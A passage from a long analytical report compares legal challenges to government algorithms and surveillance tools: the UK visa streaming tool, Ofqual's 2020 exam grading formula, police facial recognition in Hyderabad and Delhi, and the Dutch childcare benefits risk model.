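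Refusals can still feed back into the list. A nationality can now qualify because many of its applicants claim asylum, or because officials refuse many of them under two rules on false information and deception. The second test is narrower than counting every refusal, but officials who examine one nationality's documents more closely will presumably find more false ones, which helps keep that nationality on the list.

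The Home Office's current guidance for visitor visas, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), tells officials not to base a decision on the routing, an instruction that addresses the main argument in JCWI's claim. But the routing still affects how a case proceeds, because an application rated non-complex starts with a junior official, who can approve a visa but not refuse one and must refer any doubtful case to a more senior official. In the published version, the Home Office has removed the indicators that lead directly to a "complex" rating.

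By April 2025 the Home Office had extended the method to student and family visas. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), which covers student visas, allows sorting by nationality where a ministerial authorisation covers it. *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025) rules it out. In all three versions, staff must record the reason for a rating as "outcome of streaming tool", a phrase that includes the name of the system the Home Office scrapped in 2020.

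Secrecy also affects newer systems. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office was testing or using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews and prioritise immigration cases. It also reported that officials routinely cited national security when refusing freedom of information requests. Challengers therefore still have to do the slow work of finding out what a tool does before they can write a claim.

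### How the exam algorithm set grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked schools to submit, for each subject, the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously. The teachers' A-level grades would have given an A or A* to about 38 percent of entries, compared with about 25 percent in 2019.

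In larger classes, Ofqual used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade with this formula:

share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. Ofqual used national data to predict, from students' earlier exam results, what share of this year's students (q) and of the past students (p) would get it. The term r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

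For example, a school has 20 history students and complete records. In recent years, nobody got an A*, 20 percent got an A, 40 percent a B, 30 percent a C and 10 percent a D. This year's group did slightly better in earlier exams, so its predicted share of As is 30 percent, compared with 25 percent for past students. The school's share of As becomes 20 + (30 − 25) = 25 percent. If the share of Ds falls by the same amount and nothing else changes, the school gets five As, eight Bs, six Cs and one D. Ofqual assigns these grades to the students in rank order.

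The teachers had proposed two A*s, six As, eight Bs and four Cs. Nine of the 20 students therefore drop a grade, including the best two, who cannot get an A* because nobody before them did. This example leaves out Ofqual's last step, adjusting results to keep the national pattern steady.

Ofqual kept the teachers' grades where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. This made statistical sense, because a few past results predict little. But private schools have more small classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grading. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives. Overall, Ofqual lowered about 39 percent of teachers' A-level grades, nearly all by one grade.

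### Letters, protests and the reversal

Students received their results on 13 August. Within days Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in west London, sent Ofqual a legal letter with Foxglove's support, and the Good Law Project backed another group of students. The students' best argument was that Ofqual had exceeded its powers. The law required it to ensure that grades reliably indicated what a student knew and could do, but the algorithm measured a school's past performance. They also argued that the algorithm broke the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. Ofqual replied that the decisions were not fully automated, because teachers had ranked the students and exam board staff were involved.

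No court had time to consider any of this. Students protested in Westminster, Conservative MPs complained about grades in their constituencies, and universities withdrew offers. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and suspended them the same evening. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had ruled out a U-turn, but on 17 August he and Ofqual let students have the grades their teachers had estimated, or the algorithm's if higher. GCSE students, who are mostly 16, got their results three days later under the same rule, so the algorithm did not lower any official GCSE grade.

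Political pressure would almost certainly have ended the algorithm even without the letters. Ofqual had barely begun to answer them when it abandoned the algorithm. Scotland had already reversed a similar scheme on 11 August, a week after its results, when its education secretary faced a vote of no confidence. The legal arguments may have made the algorithm harder to defend, but ministers faced more urgent pressure from hundreds of thousands of angry families.

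The lawsuit mattered much more in the withdrawal of the visa tool. The tool's victims lived abroad and could not vote, and the Home Office announced its decision in a lawyer's letter about the claim. Managers later told Neal's inspectors that the case had made them reconsider their approach. They also admitted that the timing was convenient, because the pandemic had cut applications enough for staff to sort them by hand. The Digital Freedom Fund, which funded the case and so has an interest in the campaign's success, thinks media coverage probably influenced the decision too.

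### What a withdrawal leaves behind

JCWI got its result about two months after filing, while Bridges had waited 22 months for his. But JCWI gave up the chance of a ruling on whether an authorisation to examine some nationalities more closely also covers software that scores them. The exam dispute also ended without a decision on whether a teacher's ranking is enough human involvement to take a grade outside the GDPR's restrictions. Dutch judges had left a similar question about SyRI open in February.

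The public learned more about the exam algorithm than about the visa tool. Ofqual published a 319-page technical report on results day, which let outsiders check the formula, but too late to prevent the harm. That spring the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts, but they never joined because the society thought the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign was too strict. The Home Office disclosed much less about the visa tool, and because the case stopped early, no judge could press it for more.

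As with India's cancelled tenders, nothing prevented either body from trying again. When the government cancelled exams a second time in January 2021, Williamson told MPs that he would trust teachers rather than algorithms. The Home Office was under no similar pressure and was using nationality again by 2021. Its managers told Neal's inspectors that they planned eventually to write closer scrutiny of some nationalities into the Immigration Rules, where it would be harder to challenge.

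## India: court petitions against facial recognition already in use

Police in Hyderabad and Delhi have faced court petitions over facial recognition software they were already using. Neither force has reportedly stopped using the software, unlike the Home Office with its visa tool. But the petitions made police describe their systems under oath, which the legal notices against the national tender did not.

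### A photograph in Hyderabad

In May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19, two police officers stopped the social activist S. Q. Masood as he rode his scooter home with his father-in-law through Shahran, a mostly Muslim part of Hyderabad. They told the two men to take off their masks and photographed them and the number plate with a tablet. Masood asked why they wanted the picture and got no answer. About a dozen officers were stationed along the road and stopping other riders too, according to The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition*.

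The tablet ran TSCOP, an app that police in Telangana, the state that includes Hyderabad, have used since 2018. It can compare a face with the photographs in CCTNS, the national police database, within moments. Masood sent the police commissioner a legal notice the same month. He asked which law allowed the photograph, whether the police had stored it, for how long, and who could see it. The police did not reply, he told South First (*How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance*, 2023).

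In December Masood petitioned the Telangana High Court to stop the state using facial recognition for law enforcement. On 3 January 2022 the court issued notice to the state, directing it to respond to the case. Unlike opponents of the national tender, who had only a specification to describe, Masood could describe a particular stop on a particular road. But like them, he did not know what the police did with the pictures. Officials had said that they deleted any photograph that produced no match, but he had no way to check.

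### What the police commissioner swore

The commissioner, C. V. Anand, responded with an affidavit that became public around the start of 2023. According to MediaNama, an Indian technology news site that reviewed it, he confirmed that Hyderabad's police used facial recognition to compare someone "moving under suspicious circumstances" with the arrested, convicted, wanted and missing people in CCTNS. He denied that they did this covertly or without consent, and that the software could track the public at large. He also denied that the police had linked the software to the city's CCTV network, but said officers could match CCTV images in specific investigations.

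Anand said that only authorised officers could use the tool and that the system automatically recorded who used it and what they did. These logs would help an investigator find an officer who had looked up a neighbour, but they would not address Masood's objection to a search that the force itself had approved.

The affidavit also listed the laws that the police relied on, and none of them fits his case well.

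| Legal basis | What it covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Criminal Procedure, section 149 | The duty of police to prevent offences for which they can arrest without a warrant | A general duty, with no mention of photographs or biometric data |
| Identification of Prisoners Act 1920 | Records of people whom police have arrested or courts have convicted | Masood was neither |
| Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 | A wider range of biometric records, again mainly of people arrested or convicted | Parliament passed it after the stop |
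| *Sadhan Haldar*, a Delhi High Court case | The use of facial recognition to trace missing children | Masood was an adult on his way home |
| Telangana Public Safety Act 2013 | CCTV surveillance | An officer took the picture by hand |

The police also argued that Covid rules required checks in 2021. A health check hardly explains why officers made Masood take off his mask. The affidavit also omitted the grounds on which officers judged people suspicious. This was its most important gap, because they were stopping one rider after another. Srinivas Kodali, a researcher at the Free Software Movement of India, told South First that such checks fall mostly on poor people and minorities. The location of Masood's stop is consistent with that, but one stop cannot prove it.

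Masood also argued that even a correct match gives police no reason to detain a person on bail, who is entitled to walk around the city.

On 21 December 2022, within weeks of press reports about the affidavit, Anand told reporters at his annual press conference, "We don't use FRS [facial recognition system] as it amounts to human rights violation." He may have meant live scanning of crowds, but he did not say so, and his statement is hard to reconcile with his sworn account. If Masood had not sued, journalists would have had little evidence to check the statement against.

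The petition was still pending in January 2023, with no sign of a ruling since. The lack of a filing deadline helped Masood, who took about seven months to go to court, but the court isn't required to rule quickly either.

### How Delhi's system changed its purpose

Delhi's police acquired facial recognition software in March 2018 to identify missing children, a use the Delhi High Court had accepted. Innefu Labs, an Indian company, supplied the software, according to Inc42's *IFF Sends Legal Notice To Govt For Surveillance Using Facial Recognition*. The police then used it for other purposes and added more people's faces to the files it searched.

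| When | What the police used it for | Whose faces they searched for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Finding missing children | Missing children |
| Independence Day and Republic Day events before December 2019 | Security | Terrorism suspects and others |
| December 2019 | Screening the crowd at a rally by the prime minister, Narendra Modi | Also people with criminal records and "law and order suspects" picked out from footage of protests |
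| July 2026 | Scanning a student protest at Jantar Mantar, the usual place for demonstrations in central Delhi | People in the force's criminal databases |

At the 2019 rally, cameras on the metal detector gates filmed everyone who entered, and the software compared them with the police's images within about five seconds. DW Akademie's *Indian protesters fear facial recognition* (2020) says that the police had not acknowledged this kind of use until The Indian Express reported it. India was then in the middle of mass protests against a new citizenship law. According to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*, a police spokesperson told The Indian Express by email that the force had started its files with terrorism suspects, then added known criminals, and then people identified through "extensive archival videography and behaviour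 analysis" at protest sites. The spokesperson said that the police had good checks against misuse and did not profile people by race or religion.

The Internet Freedom Foundation sent the Home Ministry and the police commissioner a legal notice demanding that they stop using the system, but they continued. During the same protests, Rajan Bhagat, a deputy commissioner, said, "We don't have any protesters' data, nor do we plan to store it" (The Hans India, *Use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir*). This contradicts the spokesperson's account, unless Bhagat did not count people flagged from protest footage as protesters.

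In July 2022 the police said in response to requests under India's Right to Information Act that they generally restricted the system to missing people, dead bodies and "heinous" cases, and that they treated a similarity score of 80 percent as a positive match. Deccan Herald reported that further inquiry was supposed to follow a match. According to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*, the police also said they compared pictures with photographs collected under the 1920 prisoners act.

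A score of 80 percent is the software's rating of how alike two faces are, on a scale the supplier chooses, not the chance that the match is right. How many matches are right also depends on the size of the crowd and of the database, as the South Wales figures show. Deccan Herald quoted Amazon's view that 80 percent was fine for recognising hot dogs and chairs but unsuitable for identifying people. Amazon was discussing its own software, so the comparison is loose, but the police have not published any tests of their software that would justify the figure.

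### The student protest of 2026

On 20 June 2026 students and young people began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, with police permission. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), an online collective, had called for the protest because it wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign over leaked exam papers. Protesters clashed with police in July. By 24 July the police had put four facial recognition units at the main entrances and exits, linked to their own database. Pradhan resigned on 25 July and the protesters went home, according to Chatterjee, in *CPI(M) MP moves Supreme Court against use of facial recognition tech*.

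By then the student leader Aishe Ghosh had already brought a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court. Kava and Karunakaran described the case in The News Minute during the sit-in. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* that the police denied any illegal snooping and told the judges that they recorded people only to keep order. No ruling has been reported.

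A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of parliament for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 July. Indian rules did not require him to claim that the cameras had scanned him, and he did not. In *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) wrote that, besides cameras at gates, police used drones, a surveillance vehicle called Ikshana, and smart glasses called AjnaLens that recognise faces. He also cited reports that officers used an app called Abhigyan to take fingerprints at random and check them against the national fingerprint database. He also sued the crime records bureau, because it built the app, and the makers of the vehicle and the glasses.

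He relied on the *Puttaswamy* privacy test, and his strongest argument was that the police had not met its first requirement, that a law authorize the intrusion on privacy. He argued that the Delhi police's standing orders are not legislation and in any case do not mention biometric data, and that the 2022 act does not cover people sitting at a lawful protest. He also cited an Indian Express report in which a senior officer said the police were following no rules on how long to keep the footage.

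His argument on necessity is weaker. He proposed barricades, entry checks and ordinary video as less intrusive ways to keep out people with criminal records, but none of these would let an officer identify who has a record. He would have done better to ask why a record matters. A man police once accused of robbery has the same right to protest as anyone else, and the record alone does not show that he has come to cause trouble.

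Rahim asked the court to ban facial recognition at peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law. He also asked it to order the police to delete the data, tell people on request whether they are in it, and disclose their databases, match thresholds and contracts. He wanted the companies to preserve the data during the case, delete it afterwards, and never use it to train their products. These requests matter because the protest had ended three days before he filed. He argued that the violation continues every day the police keep the data, much as the Baltimore claimants were able to continue their case after the planes stopped flying.

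### The claim about an impact assessment

According to *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), a Press Trust of India report on the petition published in The Pioneer, Rahim said that the police had confirmed in reply to an information request that they had made no privacy impact assessment.

Rahim was more cautious, writing that there was "nothing to suggest" that the police had made an assessment before the deployment and challenging them to prove that they had. The news agency may have drawn on the replies attached to the petition. Without the reply itself, the safer conclusion is that the police have not shown that they made an assessment.

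The same report also left out one of the police's stated purposes. It said the police had maintained that the software was only for missing people and for identifying the dead, but Rahim's petition includes a third category, heinous cases. That category helps the police, who can say that looking for murder suspects at a protest falls within what they announced in 2022.

Even a confirmed admission would probably matter less in Delhi than the faulty assessment did in South Wales, because British law required the police there to make an assessment. Rahim cited no Indian statute that imposes this duty. He used the missing assessment to support his argument on necessity, and asked the judges to order an assessment before each deployment if they would not impose a ban.

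### The police affidavit

On 13 August 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant and two other judges agreed to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones about the protest. They issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). The police filed an affidavit within days, and the judges heard the case again on 18 August.

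The police said the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* quotes the police as saying that the system does not create a profile of a peaceful protester "unless he has a previous criminal record". According to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*, 2,402 of the matches came from a police database called Crime Kundli and 471 from dossiers. The police said officers would act on a match only after checking on the ground that the person had been there.

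The police have a reasonable case, since there had been clashes and keeping violent offenders away from a crowd of thousands is a legitimate aim. They told the court that the system includes people accused of serious offences, not traffic violations. Officials also said it does not use Aadhaar. English judges accepted a similar argument in the London case, but London's force had published detailed rules.

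The assurance about profiles is true only in a limited sense. Software has to measure every face in a crowd to find a wanted one, and officials had told Mehrotra that the cameras capture faces in real time and compare them with police records. The police therefore scanned everyone who passed, though they may well discard the faces that don't match, as the South Wales force did.

Their answer to the objection that no law authorizes facial recognition is also incomplete. They told the judges that a statute lets them hold the biometric data of accused people. That may justify the database, but Rahim objects to scanning the crowd, and permission to keep a suspect's photograph does not extend to measuring the face of a student standing next to him. The crime records bureau had blurred the same distinction in 2019.

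### Matches with people who were in prison

The Indian Express used the affidavit to check part of the list against police, jail and court records, according to press summaries of its investigation. Sankpal (2026), in *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw*, reported that 25 of the people whom the system had placed at the protest were in jail at the time. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for people preparing for civil service exams, reports that the newspaper looked at 205 people accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. It adds that the system placed three of the 25 prisoners at the protest on 24 July, 21 on 25 July and one on 26 July.

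The 25 matches with prisoners are 12 percent of the 205, but the real error rate in this group is probably higher. A false match can fall on anyone in the database, including prisoners, while a correct match can only be of someone who is free. If a quarter of the people on file for these offences were in prison that week, 25 false matches with prisoners would imply about 100 false matches in total, nearly half the sample. If half were in prison, the total would be about 50. Mistakes in the jail records could account for some of the 25, and the sample covers only the most serious accusations, so these rates can't be applied to all 2,873.

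An error rate of 50 percent would be lower than the 72 percent in South Wales. But officers there compared the two pictures before approaching anyone, while Delhi's police gave the Supreme Court a total before they had finished checking it in the field.

It is also somewhat unclear who the 2,873 people are. Brut's *Nearly 1,000 People Identified After 20 July Parliament March Had Criminal Records* says that a police report in July counted 989 people with criminal records among them, but in the affidavit the police said that all 2,873 had records. Civilsdaily reports that the affidavit put 1,884 people in a residual category of other offences, which leaves exactly 989. Most likely, the July figure counted only people accused of the named serious crimes. If so, the police did not specify the alleged offences of about two-thirds of the people matched, which is hard to reconcile with their claim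 that the database holds only serious offenders. The police also said that their investigation team would examine only those of the 2,873 with serious past offences, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*, so they evidently did not think that everyone on the list was a serious offender.

### Sworn answers, continued use

On 18 August the Supreme Court said it would set up a committee to examine alleged police excesses at the protest, a separate question from whether the cameras were lawful. Civilsdaily reports that the court later quashed all the criminal cases arising from the student protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people whom the software had identified. If that summary is accurate, the judges allowed officials to act on the matches before deciding whether the police could lawfully make them. The order's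 effect depends heavily on whether it requires the field checks to be done before the government proceeds. As of early September 2026 the court had not ruled on the technology, and there was no report that it had restrained its use.

In both cities, the police disclosed more in response to a court case than to a letter. Hyderabad's commissioner ignored Masood's notice but had to answer his petition. The crime records bureau replied to the foundation's notice in 2019 and then tried to recall its reply, which would be far harder to do with a sworn court statement. The Delhi affidavit was more useful than Anand's because it contained numbers. Anand described his safeguards only in general terms, so nobody could check whether they worked.

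Delhi's police are meanwhile extending their facial recognition cameras under the Safe City programme, according to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. The article reports that the police credit the technology with helping to solve 16 cases in Sarai Rohilla and 13 in Bara Hindu Rao. Judges who consider a ban will have to weigh results like these, which did not exist when the police bought the software.

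An earlier lawsuit in Delhi might not have gone better. A lawsuit in March 2018 would have asked a court to stop the police from using the software to look for lost children. The case for a challenge became strong only when the police began using the software on crowds, which they did without a new tender or law that might have warned people in advance.

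## The Dutch childcare benefits model: a harm no early challenge caught

When the Dutch coalition sued over SyRI in March 2018, the tax administration had already been scoring childcare benefit claims with a different risk model for about five years. No campaigner challenged that model before its launch, and hardly anyone outside the tax administration knew about it. The scandal over these benefits, known in Dutch as the *toeslagenaffaire*, brought down the government in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm, although people often blame the scandal on an algorithm.

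### How the model scored a claim

The benefits office, part of the tax administration, helps parents pay for childcare. It pays in advance, before checking most claims, and later reclaims any overpayments. This design is vulnerable to fraud. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* lists the resulting outcry among the causes of the harsh policy that followed.

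The office started using its risk model the same year. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later examined the model in detail in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). Staff trained the software on examples of correct and incorrect claims, which produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month the software scored all applications between 0 and 1, and staff checked the riskiest by hand. An employee said they checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The office told the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

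The model estimated the risk that a claim was incorrect, which is a much broader category than fraud. Its examples of incorrect claims could include parents who had misunderstood the form as well as people who had committed fraud. The officials who checked a claim could not see which indicators had raised its score, so they did not know what to clarify with the parent.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office said it had used this indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The office's director said not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough to make the score high on its own. On the May 2018 scorecard, the scores for the two possible answers differed by nine points.

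Nationality has some bearing on a claim, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for registration or lawful residence, so it treated all foreigners alike, including those who qualified, such as a French parent registered with a Dutch municipality or an Indian parent with the right residence permit. The regulator concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary, because the office could have used less intrusive data, and that it was discriminatory.

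The model's software counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so a second nationality on file made no difference in the model. Press reports nevertheless often describe the victims of this discrimination as dual nationals, and NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) suggested that a second nationality on file affected people's chances of getting the benefit. Keeping records of second nationalities was a separate violation. The office should have deleted them in 2014, but in May 2018 it still had them for more than 1.4 million people.

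### From a flag to a debt

A high score could delay a payment, and the office would usually ask the parent for evidence. The director said the checks were meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments. A family whose papers were in order may have faced only some paperwork and a late payment.

For others, the check was ruinous because officials who found an irregularity reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. Suppose a family's childcare costs €14,000 a year and the benefit covers €12,000, but the parents can prove they paid only €13,500. A proportionate recovery would be about €430, the share of the benefit that corresponds to the unproven €500. Under this all-or-nothing rule, the family would owe €12,000. The office also refused affordable payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

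Some families got into trouble without a high risk score. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team to pursue organised fraud, and the team concentrated on childcare agencies and their clients. It acted on tip-offs from the police, health services and other tax departments, and its staff listed the nationalities of the parents involved. In two cases they asked for information on everyone of a particular nationality. In 2014 an official wanted an overview of claims broken down by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked odd. The administration later said the official had meant nationality.

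| Cause of harm | What it did to families | Would scrapping the model have ended it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected claims for checks, partly by nationality | Yes |
| All-or-nothing recovery | Turned small errors into debts of a year's benefit | No, because it applied however staff had found the error |
| Fraud team | Treated an agency's clients as suspects together | No, because it began with tip-offs and only occasionally looked up risk scores |
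| Accusations of intent or gross negligence | Denied parents a payment plan they could afford | No |

### How many families

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Older accounts, including Blokker's, give figures of around 35,000. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400, for a total of roughly €1.8 billion before any extra damages.

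The government has not published how many of these parents the model selected. If staff checked 100 claims a month from the start of 2013 until October 2018, when the office dropped the nationality indicator, they checked about 7,000, less than a sixth of the number of recognised victims. The figure could be much higher if they actually checked every claim that scored above 0.8.

The rules for compensation also focus on what officials did rather than on the model. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), State Secretary Sandra Palmen listed five signs that officials had been biased against a parent. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, and refusing a claim over the slightest irregularity. None of the five depends on a risk score. Still, the model was the reason officials opened the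 files of the families it flagged.

The official count may be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen rejected this, saying the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent answered. She also refused to reassess anyone, because the government had promised parents they could keep the money. The total is therefore best read as the number of parents the state decided to compensate under deliberately generous rules.

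The harm also reached their children, some of whom the authorities took into care. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter to parliament, describes an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful recoveries. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), reports that in November 2026 the Hague District Court published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

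### Why nobody sued before launch

SyRI had its own statute, so campaigners could read the law and sue over it. The childcare model had a weaker legal basis but did not face the same challenge, because no statute, decree or tender named it. It was one office's tool for supervising its own benefit, and officials ran it under general powers.

The affected parents went to court one at a time, over their own debts. The judge had to decide whether the parent had met the conditions for the benefit. How the office had selected the parent's file hardly mattered, and the parent had no way of knowing. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld all-or-nothing recoveries for years. In October 2019 it finally accepted that the law allowed the office to reclaim a proportionate amount, and in 2021 it acknowledged that it had applied the strict interpretation for too long. Before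 the 2019 ruling, a parent who proved that the selection was biased might well have still owed the money.

Dutch law would have allowed an organisation to sue in 2013 without naming a victim. If it had obtained the scorecard, it would have had a strong case against the nationality indicator, which the regulator later condemned without needing to show how it had affected any family. But the court would probably have ordered the office to remove only that indicator, out of several dozen. The office removed it anyway in October 2018, because nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect claims when staff retrained the model. The rest of the model stayed in use, and the all-or-nothing recoveries continued for another year. At best, a lawsuit could have helped most families by creating publicity that drew attention to the recoveries sooner.

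### Who uncovered it

People first noticed a pattern by looking at the debts. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Helmond, began representing parents in 2014 after the office had stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. Her husband ran the agency, so she could compare many files, while most parents and their lawyers saw only one. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of these families disproportionately harsh.

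Palmen, then a legal adviser in the office, had reached a similar view months earlier. In a March 2017 internal memo, she wrote that the office had wronged the families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. From September 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on the recoveries, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers.

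The regulator took more than three years to expose how the model used nationality. An informant told it in April 2017 that the office was recording second nationalities and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. The tax administration denied both when asked in July. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into risk profiles in February 2018 and abandoned it that December. The regulator learned from documents the office had given the Ombudsman that the office had been recording second nationalities. In April 2019 the office's director admitted that the 2017 answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

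The office's letters to the Ombudsman were more carefully worded. They said that a second nationality or a migrant background was not a rule for selecting claims, which was true, but they left out the indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator settled the matter by demanding eight scorecards. A legal notice or information request about a risk model should therefore ask for the full list of indicators, because a question about one suspected indicator can get an accurate answer that doesn't reveal the others.

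| Date | Childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Model and fraud team start work | Law passes and takes effect |
| 2017 | Tip-offs to the regulator; tax administration's false answer; Ombudsman's report | Campaigners study the few documents the ministry released |
| 2018 | Press reports begin; office drops nationality indicator | Coalition sues |
| 2019 | Director corrects the answer; Council of State changes course | Two cities end their projects |
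| 2020 | Regulator's report in July; parliamentary inquiry reports in December | Court rules against the law |
| 2021–22 | Government resigns; regulator imposes fines | Senate still considering the successor law |

The parliamentary inquiry called its report *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice". It concluded that the office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative judges. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over a separate list of suspected fraudsters, which it had found unlawful (Corder, *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach*).

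### Whether a register would have caught it

Campaigners could have found the model in 2013 if the office had been required to publish its name, purpose and indicators before using it. The Netherlands had no such rule, and European law has required data protection impact assessments only since May 2018. The ministry did write one for the office's process of intervening in claims. Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* lists profiling and scoring among the risks. It cites the European Data Protection Board, which did not exist before May 2018, so it was written at least four years after the model was introduced.

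In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use, but no law required them to fill it in. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use, and a model that helps decide who keeps a benefit would probably count. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

A register also depends on honest entries. The office that gave its regulator a false answer in 2017 could have published the same answer, and outsiders would have had no scorecard to check it against. The rule would need to let an independent body inspect the model itself before launch and after each retraining, because staff regularly added and removed indicators.

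The Dutch regulator now does some of this, years after many of the systems went into use. Its 2023 annual report said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Since 2024 the regulator has supervised the tax administration under a special arrangement that covers selection tools, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains. In 2025 the investigative site Follow the Money reported that the regulator considered more than 50 of the administration's algorithms unlawful. The administration called that exaggerated, because the regulator had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected to the arrangement in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant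 to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), arguing that the regulator had begun to act as an adviser to the office it was supposed to police.

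## When challenges work, what they reveal and what they miss

Nobody took the Dutch childcare model itself to court, but a regulator eventually condemned part of it. The table compares it with systems that people did challenge, ordered from the earliest stage to the latest. It leaves out suits that failed for lack of standing, such as EPIC's attempts to enforce privacy assessments, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's suit for records about Medicare's AI trial, in which the Foundation did not ask a judge to stop anything.

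| System | Stage | Who challenged it | Main argument and result | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media hub, India | Tender | A state legislator | Mass monitoring of messages; no ruling | Little beyond the tender | Ministry withdrew the tender |
| National face matching, India | Tender | Internet Freedom Foundation, by notice | No statute; never went to court | The Bureau relied on a Cabinet note | Bureau removed live cameras, then issued a new tender in 2021 |
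| Election monitoring, India | Tender | Internet Freedom Foundation, by letter | Voters' privacy; never went to court | The Election Commission said it had not approved the tender | Commission had it cancelled within days |
| Police data analysis, Hamburg | Law passed, no software | Six people | Law set too low a bar; won | Almost nothing, as there was no software | Court struck down the power |
| School face gates, Marseille and Nice | Approved, not started | Campaign groups and parents | Region lacked the power, and pupils could not freely consent; won | The region's plan for consent forms | Court annulled the trial; pupils entered as before |
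| Surveillance planes, Baltimore | About to launch | A think tank and two residents | Searches without a warrant; won on appeal | Analysts watched a home, and the contractor kept old images | Flights had ended; settlement bars a restart |
| Live facial recognition, South Wales | Trial | Edward Bridges | Vague rules and no proper check for bias; won | 72 percent of alerts were false | Police wrote new rules and resumed in 2022 |
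| SyRI, Netherlands | In use, but rarely | Campaign groups and a union | Too little transparency and outside checking; won | A points system and a few indicators | Court disapplied the law; a new data-pooling law took effect in 2025 |
| Police data analysis, Hesse | In use | Five people | Law set too low a bar; won | About 14,000 uses a year | Court set conditions; the state's new law faces a new complaint |
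| Visa tool, UK | In use | An immigration charity | Discrimination by nationality; no ruling | Little about how it weighed factors | Home Office dropped it, then used nationality again |
| Exam algorithm, England | Results issued | Students, by letter | Regulator exceeded its powers; no ruling | The formula, which Ofqual published | Teachers' grades replaced it |
| Live facial recognition, London | In use | Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo | Rules too loose; lost | How police choose hotspots, and how often alerts are false | Police are adding fixed cameras |
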